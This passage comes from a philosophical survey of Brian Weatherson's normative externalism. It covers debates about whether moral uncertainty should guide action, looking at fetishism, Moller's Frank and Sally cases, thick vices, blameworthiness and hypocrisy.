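He takes this step from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994), which distinguishes two ways of wanting to do what is right. Hicks illustrates the distinction in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* with two people, both assumed to be morally obliged to give their spare money to charity. Alicia rarely thinks about her obligations but wants to give the money away. She wants to do the right thing *de re*, because what she wants to do is in fact right. Albert would rather keep his money and isn't sure that he has to give it away, but he wants to do whatever morality requires. He wants to do the right thing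 *de dicto*, because he wants to do it under the description "the right thing".

Smith was arguing against philosophers who deny that moral judgments motivate people by themselves. He thought they could explain why a good person's motives follow her moral judgments only by appealing to a desire to do what is right as such. He objected that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the well-being of their families and friends. He called caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". Weatherson agrees. A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child does so because the child needs rescuing, not because rescuing is right.

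Sepielli denies that Martha would need the fetishistic motive. If she has some credence that the cow's interests matter, those interests can move her directly, though less strongly than if she were certain. Sepielli thinks Weatherson treats valuing as all or nothing when he says that she does not value them. Someone may drive to a shop without believing it is open, as long as she thinks it might be. In a 2002 paper, Smith himself held that how strongly a moral judgment motivates a rational person depends on how important she judges the matter to be and how confident she is. According to Sepielli, Smith did not think that uncertain judgments motivate people in a more fetishistic way than certain ones.

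If someone asked Martha why she ordered the tofu, she would probably answer that eating the cow might be very wrong. Sepielli thinks this answer reveals little about her motive, because she mentions her uncertainty to avoid misleading people. If she mentioned only the cow's interests, they would think she was convinced that those interests mattered.

He also points out that many moral doubts are about how to weigh things a person already values. Members of a medical review board may be unsure how to balance patients' autonomy against their well-being, but they can care about both, so we need not suppose that only a concern for rightness moves them.

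Weatherson does say that a small change in someone's credence about what is valuable need not change what she values, so Martha could have a slight doubt about cows without caring about them at all. But Sepielli has the stronger argument on this point. He needs only the possibility that she cares a little, because Weatherson's argument requires that nobody in her position could play it safe without the bad motive.

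### Whether the motive is a fault

Smith objected to people who care *only* about rightness as such. Sepielli points out that someone could accept this objection and still approve of a person who cares directly about others when she is confident about what matters, and aims at rightness as such only when she isn't. He finds this pattern of motives attractive.

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson makes a weaker and a stronger claim about motivation. The weaker claim is that rightness and wrongness as such should not be anyone's only motive. He thinks this is enough to defeat the "Might" Argument because, if wrongness is one consideration among many, the others may outweigh it. But Moller already allows for this. To refute Moller, Weatherson needs the stronger claim, that rightness and wrongness as such should not be any part of anyone's motivation. He believes this too, though he admits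 that it seems implausible at first and that his defence of it is among the least developed parts of the paper. *Normative Externalism* also has a section on a weak principle about motivation and another on a strong one.

Acts of conscience are one difficulty, because we often admire people who make great sacrifices and say they did so because it was right. Weatherson admits that he has to "bite some bullets here". He says that such a person is really acting on something she values, such as freedom, justice or keeping promises, though she may not be able to put that value into words. He concedes that she would not describe her motive this way, but replies that people do not always know their own motives. This reply also helps Sepielli, because Martha, who says she is avoiding a possible wrong, may likewise be acting out of concern for the cow.

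Moral reflection is another difficulty, since people who stop to ask what would be best seem to care about goodness as such. Weatherson agrees that they should ask, but he thinks they are trying to organise their values and reconcile the ones that conflict, not to find out about some further thing called the good.

Sepielli thinks this leaves out why they should ask. He compares moral questions with research on the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. Researchers who are wrong about DHA should look again to correct their mistake, but there is also a sense in which all of them should keep looking, because nobody has yet established its effects. Similarly, he thinks people should think more about distributive justice or the ethics of war because it is uncertain which view is correct. If he is right, moral uncertainty affects at least whether people should keep thinking. Once Martha has finished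 thinking, though, her remaining doubts might still give her no reason to order tofu.

Hicks defends the concern for rightness more directly. She says the charge of fetishism might mean that this motive makes hedging wrong, makes it vicious, or deprives it of moral worth. On the theory she considers, an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who saves a child merely because the rescue seems likely to be permissible would deserve no praise, because she is not responding to the child's distress.

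Hicks replies that uncertainty can itself create moral reasons. If a corrupt representative is blocking just laws, you have a reason to vote him out or, if you can't, to find another way of promoting just laws. In her view, moral uncertainty is an obstacle too. You have a reason to resolve it, if you can, by investigating or thinking further. Otherwise, you have a reason to find the next best way of acting permissibly, which will sometimes mean hedging if one option is safe. Someone who hedges on these grounds is responding to a genuine moral reason, so their concern with acting permissibly is not a fetish.

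Hicks argues that a person who is unsure whether to eat meat can still do the right thing, but only by accident, just as someone who doesn't know where the grocery store is could happen to drive down the right road. She refers to the philosopher Zoë Johnson King for a full defence of this idea of accidental success.

This account explains how a sincere person might come to hedge, but it assumes that she aims to act permissibly. Weatherson thinks that good people aim at more particular things, such as relieving suffering or treating others fairly. Martha knows exactly what her dinner will do to the cow, so her doubt about whether eating it is wrong doesn't prevent her from relieving suffering. The doubt is an obstacle only if she also aims to act permissibly, an aim that Weatherson calls a fetish.

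### From motives to actions

Even if Martha could order the tofu only from a bad motive, she could still have a reason to order it. Sepielli, following Kant, separates what makes an act praiseworthy from what makes it the thing to do. We would not tell someone to avoid an otherwise good act just because she was bound to do it from a bad motive. Sepielli thinks that if she avoided it for that reason, she would show an even more twisted fetishism, a preoccupation with her own motives.

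Sepielli argues that Weatherson's comparison depends on something like the principle that a rule is false if people can follow it only from a bad motive, though Weatherson never states this principle. Without it, the fact that Bob and Martha would both need odd motives doesn't show what either should do. The motive might instead be *evidence* that the rule is false, but Weatherson would still have to say what makes it false.

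Weatherson can be read more charitably. The only thing we find that might move Martha to refuse the steak is the bare possibility that eating it is wrong, and this may suggest that nothing in her situation counts against eating it. Her motive would then matter only as a sign that she has no reason to refuse. But defenders of hedging think the possibility of serious wrongness is itself a reason, so they will not be persuaded unless they already doubt that.

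Sepielli adds that he never relied on the comparison with Carla. His main argument for hedging is that people need guidance, and Weatherson answers it with the regress. Bradley (2026) counts Weatherson among several philosophers who attack the main motivation for internalism in another way, by appealing to "anti-Cartesianism", roughly the view that people do not always know their own minds. If that view is correct, a person may sometimes be unable to tell how to follow even a rule that depends only on her own credences.

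### Helping a friend, reporting her or doing nothing

In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson also argues against the symmetry using a choice between three options. He models it on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Field retells in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug B will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Weatherson agrees that she should prescribe B, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

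In Russell's moral version, a woman's friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion, and the woman is unsure whether that is morally like killing a three-year-old child. She can help her friend get it, report her to the authorities, or do nothing. Helping may make her an accomplice to something like murder, while reporting her friend may violate the friend's autonomy and betray their friendship. Doing nothing avoids both dangers, so it seems to correspond to drug B.

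If she were uncertain only about the facts, Weatherson would tell her to take the safe middle option and neither report her friend nor help her. But her uncertainty is moral, and he thinks she should not take that option. If the abortion is like murder, she should report her friend, and if it isn't, she should help her. Doing neither is wrong in both cases, and on his view it is still wrong when she cannot tell which case she is in.

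Many people will share his dislike of doing nothing, but that dislike may have little to do with the kind of uncertainty involved. Drug B does the patient some good. Doing nothing about the abortion is less safe than it looks, because the woman lets it happen if it is like murder and leaves her friend without help if it is permissible.

Field offers a moral case with a better middle option. Tanishka is a doctor whose patient feels that his healthy left leg is not his own and wants her to amputate it. She is unsure whether respecting his autonomy matters more than avoiding harm. She could amputate, or she could refuse and keep him under surveillance so that he does not try it himself. She thinks one of these would be very good and the other very bad. She could also refer him for psychiatric therapy, which would probably ease some of his symptoms. Field thinks she should refer him, just as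 Jackson's doctor should prescribe drug B. This verdict is more natural than doing nothing in the abortion case, though it is hard to set aside ordinary medical doubts, such as how well the patient would do after an amputation.

Field argues more broadly that moral and factual uncertainty only seem to work differently, because the cases differ in how uncertain people are, how much is at stake and how good their evidence is. In her example, steak gives Martha 20 units of pleasure and tofu gives her 5, while eating steak has a moral value of −10 if it is wrong and 0 if it isn't. If these units are comparable and Martha's credence that eating steak is wrong is 0.1, its expected moral value is 0.1 × −10 = −1, which the 15 extra units of pleasure far outweigh. Someone who treats all uncertainty alike can therefore let her eat the steak. If the possible wrong were a hundred times worse, the expected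 moral value would be −100 and she should order the tofu. Weatherson's verdict about Martha is therefore good evidence against treating moral and factual uncertainty alike only if it still holds when the possible wrong is as grave as the harm that Carla risks.

Weatherson has another argument for treating moral and factual mistakes differently, which does not depend on fetishism. Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary, and bad supplies that day make her spouse very ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, so she cannot afford to go. Both meant well, but they should react differently when they discover their mistakes. Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but need not reproach herself, while Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, even though many people sincerely shared his beliefs. Weatherson concludes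 that Hannibal acted wrongly and Hannah did not.

This is persuasive about people who are confidently mistaken. But Hannibal has no doubts, so his case doesn't show what he should have done if he had suspected that his daughter had an equal claim. A defender of hedging can agree that he acted wrongly and add that such a suspicion would have given him a reason to save for both children.

In *Does mite make right?*, Hedden (2016), who also objects that hedging is fetishistic, offers a different explanation of the asymmetry. Hedden argues that people need a theory of how to act under factual uncertainty partly because some facts are inaccessible to them even in principle, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle. But this does not distinguish Martha from Carla, who could in principle have the syrup tested and must still leave it out of the cake until she does.

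Weatherson admits that he cannot fully explain why moral doubts should work so differently from doubts about ordinary facts. His view fits theories on which talk of moral facts does not mean quite the same thing as talk of ordinary facts. He would also like it to be compatible with a thorough moral realism, on which moral facts are as real as any others. He would then need to show that a truth's metaphysical status has little to do with its role in deciding how to act, which he says is "more than I know how to do now".

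## Which risks and faults Weatherson still recognises

Weatherson's claim that moral doubts should not affect what people do is narrower than it may seem. Someone who hesitates over meat or abortion may be unsure about several different things, and Weatherson accepts that many of these doubts should affect the decision. His reply to one of Moller's examples shows how he separates them from the doubts he excludes.

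### Frank and Sally

In Moller's example, Frank is the dean of a large medical school and has to choose between two plans for some important research. The only difference seems to be that plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible. Six think plan A is permissible too, but four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the committee and has no time to study the question himself. He chooses plan A to avoid the extra paperwork. Moller expects readers to object, and thinks the obvious objection is that Frank gives too little weight to the chance of wrongdoing.

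Weatherson agrees that Frank should not choose plan A, at least if plan B really is permissible, but for different reasons. A dean has a duty to reflect his school's policies and viewpoints, so ignoring its advisory committee is bad practice. More importantly, unless the four dissenters are crazy, some fact about plan A must have alarmed them. If Frank doesn't know what it is, he is taking a factual risk, as Carla does with her unlabelled bottle. If he does know, Weatherson thinks his conduct is worse, because he would be authorising an experiment for his own convenience, knowing what it will do to people and that intelligent people think it impermissible. Even a busy dean should roughly assess the benefits and drawbacks.

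To isolate the moral doubt, Weatherson changes the case so that Frank and the committee all know everything relevant about both plans, including which plans maximise expected utility and who would be entitled to complain. Both plans pass every such test, except that plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The four dissenters are committed Kantians who think they can answer the best recent objections to Kant. Weatherson thinks their opinion should not matter "one whit". Frank already knew that plan A broke Kant's rule. He has learned only that people he admires think the rule is central to morality, and this could move him only if he had the fetishistic concern for rightness as such.

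In general, Weatherson thinks Frank should listen to the minority if they know something about the plans' effects that he does not, but not if they merely hold a different moral theory.

The Kantian version is persuasive partly because nobody affected by plan A would have grounds for complaint. It is hard to believe such a plan could be a catastrophe, so a defender of hedging can say Frank may ignore the Kantians because they are very unlikely to be right. Ordinary moral disagreements are different. Suppose four members think plan A exploits patients too ill to refuse, while the other six think the patients' signed consent is enough. They all know the same facts and none of them needs a theory of ethics, but the four may have seen the importance of something the others overlooked. Weatherson would presumably tell Frank to think about the patients, not the number of dissenters. But Frank has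 little time to do that, and four people he trusts have already thought about the patients.

Moller admits that Frank's case is unusual because Frank cannot see the moral considerations himself, so Moller adds a case in which the agent can. Sally has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now severely disabled, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits a month, she will conceive a healthy child. She reasons that conceiving now would harm nobody, since this child would otherwise never exist and a child conceived next month would be a different child. She knows that some moral principles condemn acts that harm no particular person, and she thinks it only slightly more likely than not that these principles are mistaken. If they are correct, conceiving now is probably deeply wrong, but she does it anyway because it is slightly more convenient.

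Moller thinks that, whether or not Sally is right about harm, she is open to criticism even from her own point of view because she gives too little weight to avoiding wrongdoing.

Weatherson's 2014 paper discusses only Frank, and *Normative Externalism* returns to Moller in a short section called "Moller's Example", so what he should say about Sally has to be inferred from his general view. She knows the relevant facts, so he cannot say she is taking a factual risk. If the principles she doubts are correct, she acts wrongly for the reasons those principles give, and her uncertainty adds no further wrong. If they are mistaken, she does nothing wrong, even though she came close to accepting them.

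This is harder to accept than his verdict about Martha, because Sally has much more doubt and gains almost nothing. Weatherson could say that readers suspect her of caring too little about her future child, which would be a fault in its own right. He could also point to her lingering sense that something is wrong, since he allows that people can act on a value they cannot put into words. Sally might then wait for that reason without being a fetishist. But if nothing of value is at stake, he has to say that her doubt does not matter. Anyone who cannot believe this has a reason to prefer Moller's view.

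### Souls and other facts

Weatherson is much stricter about doubts over what a cow or a fetus is. He imagines someone who thinks killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and who sees a real chance that cows or fetuses have souls. He says that if she eats meat or has an abortion anyway, she "really is being immoral". He thinks she is as bad as people who endanger others, but he is unsure whether to call her reckless, since that word may apply only to risks that are in some sense objective.

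Moller thinks an argument from risk should not rely only on doubts about what the fetus is. Catholics have sometimes worried that it may be a human being and not a clump of cells. Moller replies that no fact about what the fetus is would by itself show that killing it was wrong. Some philosophers deny that being human is enough for full moral rights, and Thomson and Kamm defend some abortions even if the fetus has such rights.

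Weatherson avoids this difficulty because the woman in his example already has a settled view about why killing is wrong. But for an externalist, it matters whether her view is correct. If destroying a soul is not what makes killing wrong, she is not risking the kind of harm she fears, and her mistaken belief should not make her action wrong. His verdict is easier to defend if her view about souls and killing is true.

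The concession may also apply to some women in Agnes's position. Suppose the Deprivation Argument is right about why killing is wrong, and a woman accepts it but is unsure whether an early fetus has the later child's future to lose. Her doubt seems to be the same kind as a doubt about souls. Weatherson does not discuss this case, and Agnes's own doubt is about how much the fetus matters morally, but a real person could easily have both doubts. Similarly, a cook who is unsure whether lobsters feel pain is unsure about a fact, so Weatherson's argument does not justify ignoring the possibility that they do.

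Weatherson says it is an empirical question whether arguments from uncertainty about meat and abortion are mainly about facts, about virtues, or about right and wrong. He has no good evidence on this, so he cannot say how many of the arguments people make are ones he opposes.

### Cowardice, free-riding and cruelty

Some of the doubts that Weatherson accepts are clearly moral. He considers it fetishistic to be moved by wrongness, a thin moral property that only evaluates. Thick properties such as cowardice also describe, and he sees nothing fetishistic in wanting to avoid them. Someone may refuse to do something because it would be cowardly or free-riding, or because she would not like others to do the same to her. The risk that an act would be cowardly can be a reason against it, even if the act would not in fact have been cowardly.

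Weatherson offers an argument for vegetarianism based on the possibility that eating meat you haven't killed yourself is cowardly, because you are letting someone else do the dirty work. He grants that this possibility is a reason not to eat meat, but thinks it is a weak one, because this sort of cowardice is not a particularly terrible vice and eating meat probably does not display it.

For the same reason, Weatherson withdraws his general objection to Guerrero. In earlier presentations of the paper, he had extended his argument to *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. He came to doubt this extension because Guerrero's arguments can be understood as relying only on the idea that people should not risk displaying particular vices, and he has no systematic objection to arguments of that form. He does not say which vices Guerrero's argument might involve, but callousness is an obvious candidate. Douglas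 kills a pig because he likes the taste, while admitting that he does not know whether the pig matters enough to make this wrong. That arguably shows callousness even if the pig turns out not to matter.

The concession becomes larger if the possible vice is cruelty. Cruelty is usually much worse than the cowardice of leaving the killing to a butcher, and people who object to meat often call the treatment of farm animals cruel. So neither of Weatherson's reasons for discounting the argument from cowardice clearly applies. He could reply that Martha knows what happens to the cow and that, in her story, eating steak is permissible. But an act may be somewhat cruel without being wrong overall, and Martha might be less sure that eating steak isn't cruel than that it isn't wrong. He also can't object that the question of cruelty is partly a moral one, because whether it is cowardly to leave the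 killing to a butcher is partly a moral question too, and he lets doubt about that count.

The chance that eating steak is cruel therefore still gives Martha a reason to order the tofu. The reason is stronger if cruelty is more likely or would be worse, and other considerations can outweigh it. This is close to Moller's moderate view, but it concerns the risk of cruelty rather than the risk of wrongness. It uses the first two of his five factors in much the same way.

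Weatherson still denies that the possible wrongness of an act is an *extra* reason against it, but he notes that some of the motives he permits are becoming thin. His argument is compatible with refusing to do something because it violates the Golden Rule, or even the categorical imperative, though he doubts that the latter should move anyone. Most people who fear that eating meat is wrong can probably say what worries them, for example that it is cruel or unfair to animals, and he has no general objection to their caution. His argument still applies to someone who has no such worry and thinks only that the act might be wrong for some reason or other.

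### Sincere mistakes

Weatherson does not think that sincerely believing meat-eating is permissible makes it right if it is in fact wrong. He explains the relevant kind of wrongness in reply to the objection that recklessness is only *subjectively* wrong, meaning wrong in light of what the agent believes. According to this objection, showing that moral recklessness isn't objectively wrong is uninteresting, because ordinary recklessness isn't objectively wrong either.

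Weatherson returns to Hannah, whose spouse fell ill after their anniversary dinner, and Hannibal, who saved for his son's education but not his daughter's. Both made things worse, so both are open to criticism under a purely objective standard, which considers only results. Neither is under a purely subjective standard, because both did what was good given their beliefs. Since only Hannibal has reason to feel guilty, Weatherson concludes that there is a kind of wrongness between the objective and the subjective, which makes allowance for Hannah's ignorance of the facts but not for Hannibal's moral error. This intermediate standard also explains why he condemns Carla but not Martha.

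Weatherson takes the Hannibal example from Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). Harman agrees that a woman who puts cyanide in someone's coffee, thinking it is sugar, may be blameless, but she rejects Rosen's view that blameless moral ignorance excuses in the same way. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, she uses this point to argue against hedging. If people's moral doubts determined what they should do, being in the grip of a false moral view would be an excuse, and she thinks it is not.

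Weatherson agrees with Harman, and adds that even philosophers who think moral ignorance can excuse wrongdoing, such as Susan Wolf and Cheshire Calhoun, think it does so only in special circumstances. The wrongdoer may be unable to recognise those circumstances, so whether she is excused would depend on something other than how things seem to her. Their view therefore gives internalists little support.

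Weatherson's book discusses Guy, an ordinary American meat-eater. Russell allows that Guy may be to blame, but insists that not many years ago people were blameless for eating meat. He thinks a person is excused if she does the best she can with the evidence she has and should have before deciding what to do. He does not think this excuses Robespierre, who ignored cruelty right in front of him. Russell concludes that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy at all, which Weatherson denies. If Russell is right, externalism might be true of wrongness but not of blame.

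Russell's standard would probably excuse Martha if eating meat turned out to be wrong, since she has studied both the biology and the philosophy, but Weatherson's would not. Russell's standard is partly external too, though, because a person may not realise that there is evidence she should have had.

Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, argues that even an honest moral mistake is no excuse. She notes that factual ignorance removes credit as well as blame. Someone who gives a patient helpful vitamins, thinking they are poison, deserves no esteem. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huckleberry Finn would deserve no esteem for helping Jim escape from slavery, because he thinks helping is wrong. Arpaly thinks he does deserve it, since he is responding to Jim's humanity. This is a good argument against treating the two kinds of ignorance alike, but Russell could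 reply that moral ignorance reduces blame without reducing credit.

Arpaly also gives a reason to distrust the feeling that earlier meat-eaters were blameless. Her character Vera thinks everyone should be vegan, but she isn't angry with her many friends who eat meat, even though she believes most of them know they shouldn't and won't give up their favourite foods. Arpaly suggests that we may judge people by comparison with those around them, or that we find it hard to be angry about behaviour we fully expect. If so, we may be lenient towards earlier generations because almost everyone ate meat, and not because they did their best to find out whether it was wrong. This weakens Russell's example, but it doesn't undermine the principle he uses it to support.

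### Hypocrisy

Weatherson considers someone who, like Vera's friends, eats meat despite believing that it is wrong. She is almost sure that eating meat is impermissible, but it is in fact permissible. An externalist seems unable to criticise her. Weatherson replied in 2014 that externalism is only about the *most important* standards, so he can still call her a hypocrite.

Huckleberry Finn also acts against his moral beliefs, and Weatherson does not want to criticise him. He says the difference is that Huck acts to protect Jim's freedom, while the meat-eater acts for a tastier lunch. Someone who will act against her moral beliefs for a trivial, selfish gain has a bad character and is likely to do something much worse before long.

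In his 2019 book, Weatherson denies that hypocrisy is a vice. According to the chapter abstract, whenever a hypocritical act seems wrong, some other feature of the act explains why. Russell reports Weatherson's point that we wish really bad people like Robespierre had been *more* hypocritical and had failed to live up to their principles. Russell replies that hypocrisy may be a vice only in people who fail to live up to good principles, much as some promises create duties but a promise to do something horrendous does not. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes Weatherson's reason for following good principles: "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

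The two positions are closer than they look. Even in 2014, Weatherson faulted the meat-eater for her willingness to act against her beliefs for something so trivial, and not just for the mismatch between her beliefs and her conduct. But it is hard to see what grounds the book gives him for criticising her. Her lunch is permissible, so no other feature of the act makes it wrong, and her principle against eating meat is mistaken. He could still treat her behaviour as evidence of what she would do when her principles were correct, which would be a reason to distrust her but not an objection to her lunch.

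If hypocrisy is a fault, someone might use it to revive the "Might" Argument by saying that Martha and Agnes are hypocrites too. Weatherson denies that they are, and distinguishes three things a person might do:

- what she disvalues;
- what she believes to be less valuable;
- what she has *some credence* is less valuable.

He calls the first clearly hypocritical and the second similar, but sees no reason to say this of the third, which is all that Martha and Agnes do. He gives an example closely modelled on one by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Annie values her close relationship with her brother Jack, then receives evidence that makes it slightly more likely that he did something horrible. She would not value the relationship if he did it, but she is still pretty sure that he is innocent and values it just as much as before. Martha's slight doubt may likewise leave her values unchanged.

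This is a good reason to deny that Martha is a hypocrite, but it does not show that her doubts should not affect what she does. If the accusation were that Jack had hurt a child, Annie might love him as much as ever and still not ask him to babysit. Weatherson could accept this, because Annie's doubt is about a fact. He still needs the argument about fetishism to show that Martha's moral doubt gives her no reason to order the tofu.
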